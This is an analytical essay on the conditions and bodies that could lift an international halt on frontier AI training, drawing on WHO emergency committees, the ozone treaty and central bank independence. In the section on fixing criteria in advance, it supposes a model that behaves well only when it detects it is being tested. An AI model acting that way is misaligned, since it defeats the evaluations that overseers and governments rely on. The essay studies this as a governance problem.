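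Campaigners for a halt sometimes ask for more certainty than science can provide. PauseAI (2024), an activist group, would permit the training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, only if their safety "can be guaranteed". Weinberg pointed out that no finite experiment can prove anything totally harmless. Experimental evidence alone, however good, could therefore never meet PauseAI's condition if it is taken literally. PauseAI accepts that training might have to stay forbidden forever if the alignment problem turns out to be unsolvable. But if negotiators wanted an achievable standard, they would have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

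### Can scientists just report the probabilities?

Even if experts only estimate the risk and governments decide whether to accept it, the experts still have to make value judgments, according to the philosopher Richard Rudner's argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We demand more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves that question.

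An AI panel would also have to choose how much risk of error to tolerate. A model that misbehaves in 1% of tests still has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests in a row. A panel that declares a model's failure rate to be below 1% after 300 clean tests has accepted that chance of missing such a model. This may be reasonable for a customer-service chatbot but reckless for a system that could seize control of a power grid.

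Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. A batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough for monkeys but not for children, and the hypothesis that the batch is free of live virus doesn't specify who will receive it. Whoever decides how to use the batch should combine the probability with the stakes, as the two states did above. On this view, our panel would report the 5% and leave the verdict to the council of states.

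Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, and so has already judged the evidence good enough. This doesn't quite follow, because a scientist can be 5% confident of something without making a further judgment about that confidence. But a panel that has to publish a number must still choose its methods and decide when to stop investigating. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele concedes that critics rightly faulted Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, largely on practical grounds.

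American regulators tried to apply a similar division of labour to toxic chemicals. *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), by a National Research Council committee set up at the request of Congress, distinguishes risk assessment from risk management. Assessment uses the available facts to estimate harm to health. Management combines that estimate with economic, social and political concerns to choose a policy. The committee wanted agencies to keep the two clearly separate in their reasoning.

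The committee did not want to put assessors and managers in separate organisations. It argued that they needed to talk to each other, and that the basic problem was a shortage of data, which moving the assessors to a new office would not fix. An independent AI body, similarly, may not know more than existing ones. But the committee was considering the agencies of a single government. The US and China have reason to distrust each other's assessors, so a separate body could be useful to them even if it knew no more than their own experts.

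The committee also admitted that assessment itself involves policy choices. When data are incomplete, assessors must choose, for example, how to estimate the effect of a low dose from experiments at high doses. The committee called these choices "risk assessment policy" and recommended that assessors state them openly.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, shows that such choices can arise even in reading the evidence. In the 1970s, toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years and examined their livers for tumours. Regulators relied heavily on the results. Pathologists later re-examined the slides twice, once for the US Environmental Protection Agency and once at the request of the paper industry, and got different tumour counts each time. In the last review, seven pathologists used a new classification meant to make the counting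 clearer, but they still disagreed and settled doubtful slides by majority vote. Maine then relaxed its dioxin rules.

Even reading a slide can involve choosing which mistake to risk. A pathologist who counts doubtful growths as harmless could expose the public to cancer, but counting them as tumours could impose needless costs on industry. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally reduce the problem, but at the higher doses the livers showed other damage that revealed the dose. Douglas's longer study of this research, *The Use of Science in Policy-Making*, concludes that risk assessment "cannot be claimed to be value-free".

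Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how governments use science, makes the more political objection that people negotiate the line between science and policy rather than discover it. Where they draw the line determines who decides. Canada would have reason to call the acceptable level of risk a technical matter if it expected a sympathetic panel, while a government that wanted to block Canada would have reason to call it political.

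An expert's estimate is still worth more than a layperson's, just as a pathologist's opinion about a slide is worth far more than a diplomat's. But the objections mean that the states should know which mistakes their experts have chosen to avoid, and should preferably make that choice themselves.

### Fixing the criteria in advance

States can make the choice themselves by writing the criteria before anyone applies to resume. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) explains why they might want to. If the halt depended on a council of experts' estimate of the overall chance of extinction over the next 25 years, states might disagree with the council about how much unemployment matters compared with the danger of rogue AI, or about how cautious to be overall. Either disagreement would make the council's authority feel like a loss of sovereignty, and governments would be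 less willing to join. Finke suggests giving the council narrower questions that the states have already agreed are central to safety.

The case for doing so is strong. States would argue about acceptable risk once, ideally before they knew which laboratory would apply first, and write the result into a test. They could specify how capable the test system must be, how long the attackers get and how many failures are too many. They could also copy the National Research Council's proposal for "inference guidelines", which fix in advance how assessors should reason from incomplete data. The experts would then only have to check whether a laboratory had passed, much as Japan's nuclear regulator checks reactors against written standards. Developers would know what to aim for, and governments could not invent new objections each time.

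Suppose the treaty uses the trigger from the previous section, a set number of hours of attack without harmful output. Canada's laboratory submits its model, and one answer contains part of a poison recipe that also appears in many chemistry textbooks. The treaty can handle this by counting doubtful answers as failures. The states, not the graders, would then have chosen to risk a longer halt rather than a premature resumption.

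A harder problem is whether the test measures the right thing. Even a perfect score shows only that this model resisted these attackers. The higher limit would allow models trained with ten times as much compute, so somebody has to judge whether the result applies to those models too. Finke also expects developers to work hard to satisfy whatever condition the treaty sets, whether or not this serves its purpose.

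The criteria may also fail to anticipate a problem. For example, a model might pass, but a researcher might find that it behaves well only when it detects a test. If the treaty has no criterion for this and the experts must certify the model anyway, the limit rises despite this finding. If they may refuse, they regain the discretion that the criteria were supposed to remove. The National Research Council wanted its guidelines to leave room for unusual evidence, and a treaty on AI would surely need to do the same. Drafters could let the experts suspend certification when they find something the criteria do not cover, and then require the states to decide how to respond.

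Criteria fixed in advance can make most of the work technical, but they are most convincing for a single supervised run or a small increase in the limit, where the permitted system would closely resemble the tested one. For a large increase, the experts would be extrapolating to systems that nobody has seen, and the states would have to decide how much to trust the extrapolation.

### The Superintelligence Statement asks for two judges

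The best-known public demand for a prohibition makes lifting it depend on public support as well as scientific judgment. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and keep control, and "strong public buy-in". By late July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the signatories include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from left and right.

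The ban stays in place if either broad scientific consensus or public consent is missing. An expert body could report on the scientific consensus, although someone would still have to define "broad" and decide which scientists count. But it has no special authority to consent on the public's behalf. It could commission opinion polls in every member state, but a poll measures opinion on one day, and a government might reasonably insist on a vote in parliament or a referendum.

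The scientific condition also depends on more than science. It requires a consensus that superintelligence "will be" developed safely, not just that it can be. Scientists might agree that a control method works and still doubt that companies in a race would use it properly. To meet the condition as worded, they would have to predict how particular firms and governments will act, and Weinberg thought science was especially bad at predicting what particular people will do.

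Public buy-in covers objections that no safety test could resolve. The Statement's introduction lists human economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom and dignity as concerns alongside extinction. A superintelligence could be perfectly controllable and still put most people out of work, and voters might refuse it for that reason. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) opens by describing a ban until the technology "can be deployed safely", which omits the demand for public buy-in.

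PauseAI also sets two conditions, that developers know how to build powerful systems safely and that those systems be kept under democratic control. Its political condition, democratic control, differs from the Statement's call for buy-in because people could consent to a superintelligence that a single company would then run as it pleased. A treaty that adopted either pair of conditions would need a political decision as well as an expert finding.

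The Statement's phrase "not lifted before" sets only minimum conditions for ending the ban. The Statement does not call for the ban to end automatically once both conditions hold, and it names nobody to make the final decision. Scher and colleagues present their agreement as one way to implement such a prohibition, and they give the final decision to the Executive Council. The public would have a say only through the governments on the council, which at first would be those of the United States and China.

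## Do governments follow expert bodies that can only advise?

If states kept the resumption decision in a political council, an expert body could still advise the council. Two international systems already work this way. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, asks outside specialists whether a disease outbreak is an international emergency. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, three expert panels report to the member states. Governments have mostly acted on the ozone panels' reports, but they have often ignored the WHO's advice about their borders.

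### How the WHO declares an emergency and ends it

The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, define a public health emergency of international concern as an extraordinary outbreak that puts other countries at risk through international spread and may need a coordinated international response. Governments must report a possible emergency to the WHO within 24 hours.

The WHO first declared such an emergency in April 2009, over swine flu. *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009* describes the procedure. The Director-General, who heads the agency, assesses information from the affected countries and consults their governments. He or she also sets up an Emergency Committee of outside experts and asks them whether the outbreak qualifies and what countries should do. The Director-General then makes the decision and issues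 temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers at airports.

Ending an emergency takes the same two steps. The committee advises and the Director-General decides. The recommendations lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them, but the emergency has no set end date.

Each state decides its own measures. A government that restricts travel more than the WHO recommends is supposed to have scientific grounds and explain them, but the WHO can only ask it to reconsider. The experts therefore have to persuade the Director-General, who has to persuade the governments.

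### The committee and the Director-General

WHO Directors-General have nearly always taken the Emergency Committee's advice when its members could agree, but in January 2020 the members could not. *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* (Jee, 2020), written by one of the committee's 15 members, dates its first meeting to 22 and 23 January. On the first day the committee had too little data from China to reach a view. On the second it was "almost equally divided", according to *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees and Public Health Emergency* (Mullen, Potter and colleagues, 2020), and it finally said that declaring an emergency would be premature. It met again on 30 January, after many more cases had appeared outside China, and the Director-General declared an emergency that day.

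Part of the trouble was that the members had to answer yes or no. The committee complained about the "restrictive and binary nature" of the choice, as *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* notes, and the Director-General called for intermediate levels. Amendments to the Regulations, in force since September 2025, added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", but that doesn't help a committee that finds an outbreak worrying but not yet an emergency. An AI panel could avoid this problem, because a compute limit can rise in small steps. Experts split over Canada's request for 10²⁵ FLOP might still agree on 2 × 10²⁴.

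In July 2022 the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency over mpox, a viral disease. It was the first time a Director-General had overruled a committee. Mpox was spreading in countries that had never had an outbreak. The committee had advised against a declaration in June, noting that few patients were seriously ill, and in July it could not reach a consensus, with nine members reportedly against a declaration and six in favour. The members had all seen the same case numbers, so they presumably disagreed about how bad an outbreak has to be to count as an emergency, which is partly a value judgment.

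Letting one official break a deadlock is useful, but it gives that person a lot of power. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal (2022), in *The World Health Organization’s Emergency Powers*, argue that the Director-General's emergency powers raise concerns about the agency's relationship with its member states, and ask to whom the agency is accountable. The same arrangement would be much harder to accept for AI, because few governments would let one official permit a larger training run after nine of fifteen experts had advised against it.

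Tedros went further in May 2026, when he declared an emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and Uganda before any committee had met. He said that no Director-General had done this before, and that he had consulted both countries' health ministers and saw a need for urgent action (WHO, 2026). There were already almost 600 suspected cases of a type of Ebola with no approved vaccine. The committee met two days after the declaration and agreed with it. It has since advised him twice to keep the emergency in force, most recently on 17 November. By then the DRC had 11,613 confirmed cases, including 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

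It makes sense to sound an alarm before the experts meet, because the Director-General can withdraw it if it proves mistaken. The emergency power in the MIRI agreement would allow a compute limit to be tightened just as quickly, but a hasty increase in the limit would be much harder to undo.

### How consistently do the experts apply their criteria?

The committees have applied the three criteria for an emergency unevenly. Mullen and colleagues compared the criteria with 66 committee statements on nine events. In 2016, the committee on Zika recommended declaring an emergency at its first meeting without mentioning a risk of international spread or a need for a coordinated response. The committee on yellow fever that year described a risk to other countries and a need for more international support, but advised against declaring an emergency. The committee on MERS, a respiratory disease caused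 by a new coronavirus, never judged the event extraordinary, although the committees on swine flu and Zika did so partly because of gaps in knowledge about the virus.

*How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?*, which covers 101 statements up to November 2023, found the same inconsistency but also some improvement. Committees have explained themselves at greater length since the pandemic began, in statements averaging about 3,000 words, up from 1,000 before. The mpox committee was also the first to discuss all three criteria in substance. Both studies rely on official statements, so the members may have reasoned more carefully in private than those statements suggest.

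One reason for the inconsistency is that the committee has considered the effects of a declaration as well as the criteria, as it did during an earlier Ebola outbreak in the DRC. In June 2019 it called the outbreak extraordinary and acknowledged that it had spread to Uganda. It still advised against declaring an emergency, after debating how a declaration might affect the response and what unintended consequences it might have. A month later the disease reached Goma, a city of two million people, and the committee changed its advice. It also hoped that a declaration would make the world "take notice and redouble our efforts". The Director-General has worried that declarations provoke travel and trade restrictions.

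The committee was supposed to say whether an emergency existed, but it also considered how governments would react. An AI panel would face the same temptation. Its members might be convinced that the Canadian laboratory's control method worked, but withhold the finding because they expected another government to use it as an excuse for a far larger training run. Their worry might be justified, but the states would be getting a political forecast instead of the technical judgment they had asked for, and might not know it.

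Decisions to end an emergency are the closest parallel to a decision to resume training. At its fourteenth meeting, the COVID-19 committee voted to continue the emergency, partly to "maintain global attention", another reason outside the criteria. In May 2023, after deaths and hospital admissions had fallen, it advised ending the emergency, and the Director-General agreed. By then the emergency had lasted more than three years, and most governments had dropped their own restrictions without waiting for the WHO.

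Polio has been an emergency since May 2014. By early 2020 its committee had met 22 times and had always advised the Director-General to continue the emergency. It had good reason to, because the virus could still spread across borders. But the committee also argued that the world was close to eradicating polio and that complacency might undo the progress. On that reasoning, both a worsening outbreak and a nearly defeated one justify an emergency. An AI panel could likewise argue for extending a halt whether there had been an accident or a quiet year, since it could treat the quiet year as proof that the halt was working.

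Prolonging the polio emergency does fairly little harm, since it mainly produces more recommendations. A prolonged AI halt would keep training banned for everyone, so its drafters would have more reason to specify in advance what evidence should end it.

### Governments at their borders

When the WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency, it said there was "no reason for measures that unnecessarily interfere with international travel and trade". According to Clift (2020), in *Does Restricting Travel During a Pandemic Work?*, President Trump announced an entry ban the next day, and the great majority of countries later imposed bans of some kind. The WHO counted 194 countries that adopted some cross-border measure during the following months. By contrast, *Global coordination on cross-border travel and trade measures crucial to COVID-19 response* reports that at most a quarter of member states restricted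 travel or trade during the swine flu pandemic and the West African Ebola outbreak of 2013 to 2016.

The earlier figures look much better for the WHO, but they don't show that three-quarters of its members acted because of its advice. Many governments may not have wanted to close their borders over a mild influenza or a distant outbreak. COVID-19 was a stronger test because the advice conflicted with what governments wanted to do.

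The governments may also have had good reason not to follow the WHO's advice. Evidence from earlier outbreaks suggested that travel restrictions were mostly unnecessary and discouraged countries from reporting disease promptly. But as *Latest revisions to the International Health Regulations will fail to prevent future* explains, the pandemic produced substantial evidence that travellers had spread the virus around the world, and researchers began to reconsider which measures might help. The WHO's guidance was also hard to follow. *An analysis of WHO's Temporary Recommendations on international travel and trade measures* (2023) examined all seven emergencies up to that time and found the guidance so unclear and inconsistent that readers could not easily relate it to states' legal obligations.

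On 22 May 2026, the WHO told states that it did not recommend suspending flights from countries affected by Ebola or refusing entry to travellers from them (WHO, *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola*, 2026). The United States, Jordan and Bahrain had already barred travellers that week. Canada and the Bahamas announced bans four days later (The Straits Times, *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises*). Even Uganda, one of the two countries the advice was meant to protect from isolation, closed its border with the DRC for four weeks, with exceptions for food, cargo and aid workers (MyJoyOnline, *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises*).

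NDTV's *Ebola Outbreak Alert* reports that on 9 June the United States, which had left the WHO in January, urged European governments to impose restrictions similar to its own before the football World Cup. The European Commission replied that there was no evidence for more border measures. In July the US government also stopped American citizens in the DRC from flying home commercially until they had spent at least 21 days in a third country.

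Tedros visited Kampala in June and asked the countries that had restricted travel from Uganda to reconsider. He argued that Uganda was reporting its outbreak openly and that the restrictions hurt its economy while doing little to stop the disease (allAfrica, *Uganda*, 2026). An AI halt could also penalize openness. If a laboratory honestly reported an accident and other states responded by keeping the halt in force for another year, the next laboratory to have an accident would have a reason not to report it.

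In these cases governments were more cautious than the experts. A health minister will probably get into more trouble for letting in a traveller who starts an outbreak than for keeping out a thousand healthy people. Under a halt, the same caution might lead governments to reject a sound recommendation to resume. But a government whose companies led the field might resume before the experts thought it safe.

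Under the WHO system, each state can decide on its own to depart from expert advice. If a halt to frontier AI training worked the same way, it would end as soon as one government with enough AI chips disagreed with the experts. A halt therefore needs a joint decision that binds the states that voted against it, even if the experts behind that decision can only advise.

### How the ozone treaty turned reports into limits

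The Montreal Protocol has three expert panels that advise its member governments. The Scientific Assessment Panel reports on the ozone layer and the chemicals that damage it. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies how the extra ultraviolet light that a damaged ozone layer lets through affects people, crops and wildlife. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel works out which industries can switch to substitutes and what it would cost them.

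The treaty requires states to review its limits at least every four years, using the panels' assessments. The technology panel also reports every year, with help from specialist committees on subjects such as refrigeration and firefighting. The panels cannot change a limit. Diplomats discuss the reports in a working group, and any state that wants a tighter limit then proposes it to the annual meeting of the parties.

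States can tighten the limits on a chemical already in the treaty through a procedure called adjustment. If they cannot reach consensus, they can decide by two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment binds every party, including those that opposed it, and normally takes effect six months after formal notice, without further ratification. The parties have always reached consensus, but the voting rule means that one reluctant government cannot count on blocking the rest. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

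States tightened the limits quickly. In 1987 they agreed to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. The panels delivered their first assessments in 1989, and a year later in London states agreed to end production almost entirely by 2000. After the next assessments, in 1991, states moved the deadline for developed countries forward to 1996.

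The panels deserve only part of the credit for this. Negotiators also knew about the ozone hole over Antarctica, and DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, had announced in 1988 that it would stop making the gases. But the panels gave governments a common account of the damage and of what industry could do about it, and the adjustment procedure let them act on it quickly.

A halt agreement could use the ozone procedure, but the US and China would probably not accept its voting rule for frontier AI. Under that rule, a large enough majority could grant Canada's request even if both countries voted against it. The veto in the MIRI agreement avoids this problem but removes much of the benefit of adjustment.

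### Methyl bromide

CFCs were a fairly easy case because substitutes arrived quickly. Methyl bromide was harder. Farmers used this gas to kill pests in soil before planting strawberries and tomatoes, and some had no alternative that worked as well at a similar price. These growers also had influential supporters in government.

States added methyl bromide to the treaty in 1992 and agreed in 1997 that developed countries would phase it out by 2005. They also allowed exemptions for "critical" uses. A use qualified only if it had no technically and economically feasible alternative and losing the gas would cause a significant market disruption. Governments also had to show that they were trying to reduce emissions and find alternatives.

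To get an exemption, a government nominates the amount of methyl bromide it wants. The technology panel's methyl bromide committee checks the nomination against the criteria and recommends an amount, which may be smaller or zero. The meeting of the parties then decides how much to grant. If the experts have real influence, the grant should follow their recommendation when it differs from the nomination.

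The first round went badly. For 2005 the United States asked for 39% of the amount it had used in 1991, the treaty's reference year. The parties could not agree on the exemptions at their regular meeting in November 2003, so they held an extraordinary one the following March, where they granted the US 35%. Later additions brought this to about 37%. The US limit for 2004 had been 30%, so the country was allowed to use more of the gas in the year it was supposed to stop than in the year before, although some had to come from existing stocks. An American environmental group challenged the exemptions in court and lost.

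The drop from 39% to 35% doesn't show how much influence the experts had, because diplomats can also bargain a nomination down. The disputes that followed are better evidence. The US contested reductions the committee had recommended, and states had to leave some of the 2006 exemptions to a second extraordinary meeting. They also revised the committee's working rules, asking it to explain its reasoning and the standard assumptions behind its figures. Canada's negotiators would probably want the same explanations from an AI panel that had halved their request.

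In later rounds, the amounts granted generally matched what the committee recommended, and they kept shrinking. For 2016, the last year it used the procedure, the US received about 235 tonnes, less than 1% of its 1991 use. But by then growers had better alternatives and governments had less at stake. The committee had the least influence in the first years, when its advice would have been hardest to carry out.

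The exemption process also had a large gap. States left fumigation for quarantine, such as treating timber before export, outside the phase-out, so they never had to nominate those uses. An AI treaty that exempted military systems from the start would have the same gap, however good its experts were.

### Which of these advantages would an AI halt have?

Ozone experts could measure whether their advice was working. Instruments on the ground and on satellites track the ozone layer, and air samples show how much of each chemical is in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas that states had banned years earlier, were rising again. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions later fell. An AI body could count chips and perhaps measure the electricity they use, but no instrument measures the chance of losing control of a future system.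 After a year without incidents, two governments could disagree about whether the danger had gone down.

Under a compute limit, hospitals and software companies could keep using existing models as substitutes for new ones, and many would hardly notice the difference. But no substitute would satisfy a government that wants the most capable system in the world. Advice to keep waiting would therefore burden the governments whose consent matters most, as the methyl bromide advice burdened countries with large strawberry farms.

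The technology panel also drew on people from the companies that made or used the chemicals. They knew which alternatives worked in a factory and could tell when a firm was exaggerating the difficulty of switching. This carried a risk of bias, but some of the companies stood to make money by selling substitutes, so tighter limits suited them.

Frontier AI companies have similar knowledge, and a panel without it would struggle to judge a control method. But nearly all of them would profit from an early resumption, and few companies would have a financial interest in a longer halt. Critics raised a similar worry about the WHO's 2009 influenza advisers, some of whom had ties to drug makers. An AI panel could still question industry engineers without giving them a vote on its findings.

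The easiest feature to copy is the regular report. The ozone panels return to the same questions on a known schedule, so a government that rejects their advice knows it will face the subject again. Delegates also get used to working with the same experts. But four years between AI assessments would be much too long. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, a compute limit left unchanged for four years would end up allowing systems that would have needed 81 times as much compute when the limit was set. The WHO's three-month schedule would be closer to what a halt needs, at least for checking whether the limit is still tight enough.

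### Advice to loosen

Most of the ozone panels' influential advice was to tighten limits. If states ignored it, the old limits stayed in force and the ozone layer suffered more damage, but the panels could return with better evidence. If states followed it and the panels were wrong, industry spent money on substitutes it didn't need. Under a halt on frontier AI training, most of the pressure on the experts would be to recommend looser limits, and the harm from following bad advice would be harder to repair than the harm from ignoring good advice.

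This makes the methyl bromide exemptions a better precedent than the CFC limits, because they also allowed governments exceptions to a general ban. The exemptions worked by keeping each request small and specific. A government had to name the crop and the amount, explain why no alternative would work, and apply again for the next year. An exceptions clause like the one in the MIRI agreement could set similar requirements for Canada to carry out a single supervised training run.

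Annual renewal would protect states less with AI training than it did with a pesticide, because a farmer whose exemption expired had to stop using the gas, while Canada's laboratory would keep the model it had trained. The experts would therefore need to give their advice before the training run started, and the treaty would need a separate rule on who may keep and use the model.

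## Can central bank independence be copied?

Central banks are the best-known example of governments giving unelected experts binding authority. When the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, raises interest rates, borrowing costs more and some people lose their jobs, but the president cannot overrule the decision. Supporters of a halt might hope that politicians who accept this arrangement for monetary policy would also accept it for the decision to resume frontier AI training.

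### Why a promise of low inflation is hard to believe

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government that always does what is best at the moment can end up worse off than one that has bound itself in advance, because people act on what they expect the government to do later. The economist Stanley Fischer recalled in 1988 that the case for binding monetary policy to a rule had looked weak until 1977, because a policymaker with discretion could always choose to do what the rule required.

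One of their examples is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build there, and it could announce that it will never pay for dams. But people know that once the houses exist, the government will want to protect them. So they build, and the government pays for the dams. A law against building there would have avoided that expense.

With inflation, the temptation comes from surprise. If prices rise faster than workers and firms expected when they agreed on wages, labour turns out to be cheap and firms hire more people. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, describe the government's position with a loss function:

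L = ½aπ² − b(π − πᵉ)

L is the government's loss, π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation the public expected. The number a measures how much the government dislikes inflation, and b measures how much it gains from each point of unexpected inflation. Output rises above its normal level only if inflation exceeds expectations.

Suppose a = 0.5 and b = 2. Once workers have signed their contracts, expected inflation, πᵉ, can no longer change. For the government, another point of inflation then brings aπ of harm and b of benefit, so it keeps raising inflation until aπ = b. That gives π = b/a = 2 ÷ 0.5, or 4%, which the public can also work out.

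| Public expects | Government delivers | Effect on output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | None | 0 |
| 0% | 4% | Boom | −4 (a gain) |
| 4% | 4% | None | 4 |
| 4% | 0% | Recession | 8 |

A government that people trusted to deliver zero inflation would gain extra output by delivering 4% instead. People foresee this and expect 4%, so the country gets 4% inflation and no extra output. Delivering zero inflation when people expect 4% would make things worse, because wages would already have risen in anticipation and firms would lay people off. If the government could bind itself to zero inflation before anyone signed a contract, it would have the same output and no inflation. Kydland and Prescott stress that policymakers who produce this outcome are not "stupid or evil".

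Barro and Gordon show that concern for its reputation can lead a government to keep its word, if breaking it would make people expect high inflation afterwards. If the distrust lasts one year, the lowest inflation the government can credibly promise in this example is 4 × (1 − q) ÷ (1 + q), where q is the weight it gives next year relative to this one. That is about 0.2% for a patient government with q = 0.9, and about 1.3% for one fighting an election with q = 0.5.

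Kydland and Prescott themselves recommended simple rules that politicians could change only slowly, for instance because changes took effect two years after Congress passed them. The economist Kenneth Rogoff made the case for delegation in 1985, proposing that governments appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the example, a banker with a = 2 would choose 1% instead of 4%. But such a banker does too little to protect jobs after an unexpected event such as a jump in oil prices, so Rogoff did not want one who cared only about inflation.

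Governments can also limit what they hand over. In 1994, Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer distinguished between the freedom to choose the goal and the freedom to choose the instrument. In Britain, the government sets the inflation target and the Bank of England picks the interest rate it thinks will meet it. The Fed has somewhat more freedom. Congress told it to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, and the Fed decided that stable prices meant 2% inflation. If a halt followed the British model, states would set the acceptable level of risk, which is a value judgment, and experts would choose the compute limit to meet it.

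### Does independence lower inflation?

The classic evidence comes from Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers, who in 1993 ranked the central banks of 16 rich countries by independence and compared the ranking with inflation from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which ranked near the bottom. Independence had no visible relation to growth or unemployment. This roughly matches the model, in which commitment lowers inflation without reducing output.

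Results from larger samples were more mixed. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) studied up to 72 countries and found that legal independence was associated with low inflation in rich countries but not in poorer ones. In the poorer countries, how often the head of the central bank was replaced was a better predictor of inflation. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez (2020) later found that developing countries with more legally independent central banks did have lower inflation, and that the effect was stronger in democracies.

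Critics doubt that central bank independence causes low inflation. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that countries with a financial sector strongly opposed to inflation tend to get both low inflation and an independent bank. Germans also remembered the hyperinflation of 1923, and would probably have punished an inflationary government even without an independent central bank. Many countries made their banks independent in the 1990s, when inflation was falling almost everywhere, so the timing of the reforms doesn't show whether independence lowered it.

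Thomas Drechsel (2024) sought stronger causal evidence by collecting records of personal contacts between American presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. He used President Nixon's campaign for lower interest rates in the early 1970s to identify which contacts amounted to pressure. He estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon's, sustained for six months, would raise the price level by more than 8% with no gain in output. The estimate depends heavily on one president, but it fits the model well, and it measures political interference directly instead of inferring it from a statute.

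Central bank independence probably helps keep inflation down, at least where politicians respect it in practice. Whether independence would help a body with a different job depends on how similar that job is to a central bank's.

### How far the analogy goes

A halt would create similar temptations. A government might sincerely promise to wait for good evidence of safety, and then face a recession or an election while its companies insisted that one large training run would put the country ahead. As with inflation, expecting the government to break its promise does damage before it does so. Companies that expected an early end to the halt would build data centres big enough for the forbidden runs, and then point to the idle buildings as a reason to resume, just as houses built on a flood plain lead governments to build dams. A rival government that also expected an early end would have reason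 to start a secret project.

States may also be tempted to break the promise to reopen. Kydland and Prescott's second example, patents, involves the same problem. Once an invention exists, society would gain by cancelling the patent and letting everyone use the idea, but inventors who expected this would not invent. Suppose Canada's laboratory spends years on its control method because the treaty promises a higher limit to anyone who finds one. Once the laboratory publishes the method, the other states have what they wanted and could refuse the increase. Laboratories that foresaw this would do less safety research. An expert body with binding authority could make both promises more believable, which is the best argument for copying central banks.

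Reputation would do less to deter a government from breaking a halt on frontier AI training than it does to deter surprise inflation. A government that creates surprise inflation has to deal with the same workers and firms the next year, but one that broke a halt and gained a decisive lead in AI might not need anyone's trust again.

Central banks can also recover from their mistakes. In 2021 the Fed expected inflation to fade on its own, and it raised rates too late. Monthly price figures showed the error. By June 2022, American prices were 9.1% higher than a year before, and the Fed raised its main interest rate from near zero to above 5% in sixteen months. Inflation was back to about 3% by the middle of 2023. The mistake hurt households, but the Fed could see it and correct it, whereas an AI panel would be unable to do either with its own mistakes.

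Americans came to accept a central bank partly because they had suffered without one. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts recounts that Congress let the charter of the First Bank of the United States expire in 1811, and that the financial chaos after the War of 1812 persuaded even former opponents to charter a second. President Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of that bank's charter in 1832. Congress created the Fed in 1913, after five more financial panics. Countries would have to trust an AI body without similar experience, because the disaster that showed why they needed one might be irreversible.

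A central bank also carries out its own decisions. The Fed can change the interest rate it pays to commercial banks without asking a ministry. An AI panel could refuse permission for a training run, but national police and inspectors would have to enforce the refusal. If their government wanted the run to go ahead, the panel could do little to stop it, even though its decision was binding.

Most central banks belong to one country, with one legislature to set the goal and one set of courts to settle disputes. The European Central Bank is the main exception. It sets interest rates for all the countries that use the euro, and the treaties that protect its independence can change only if every member of the European Union agrees. So governments can delegate binding authority across borders. But unlike the US and China, the euro's founders already shared a court, a parliament and a common market,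 and none of them was preparing for a possible war with another.

### Tucker's tests

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set out in *Unelected Power* (2018) when a democracy may legitimately hand decisions to officials whom voters can't remove. He defends independent central banks but wants conditions on such delegation. His tests concern domestic agencies, so applying them to an international body goes somewhat beyond his argument.

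Tucker asks whether lawmakers can state the goal clearly enough for others to judge the result. A 2% inflation target easily meets that test, but "resume when it is safe" does not. A rule that ties resumption to certification would come closer.

He also wants society's preferences to be fairly settled, as they are on inflation, since hardly anyone campaigns for it to be high. Governments that had signed a halt could still disagree about whether another year of waiting was worthwhile, like the two states in the earlier invented example.

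There must also be a commitment problem, meaning that politicians would struggle to keep to the public's purpose if they held the power themselves. A resumption body meets this condition most convincingly, for the reasons the flood plain and patent examples illustrate.

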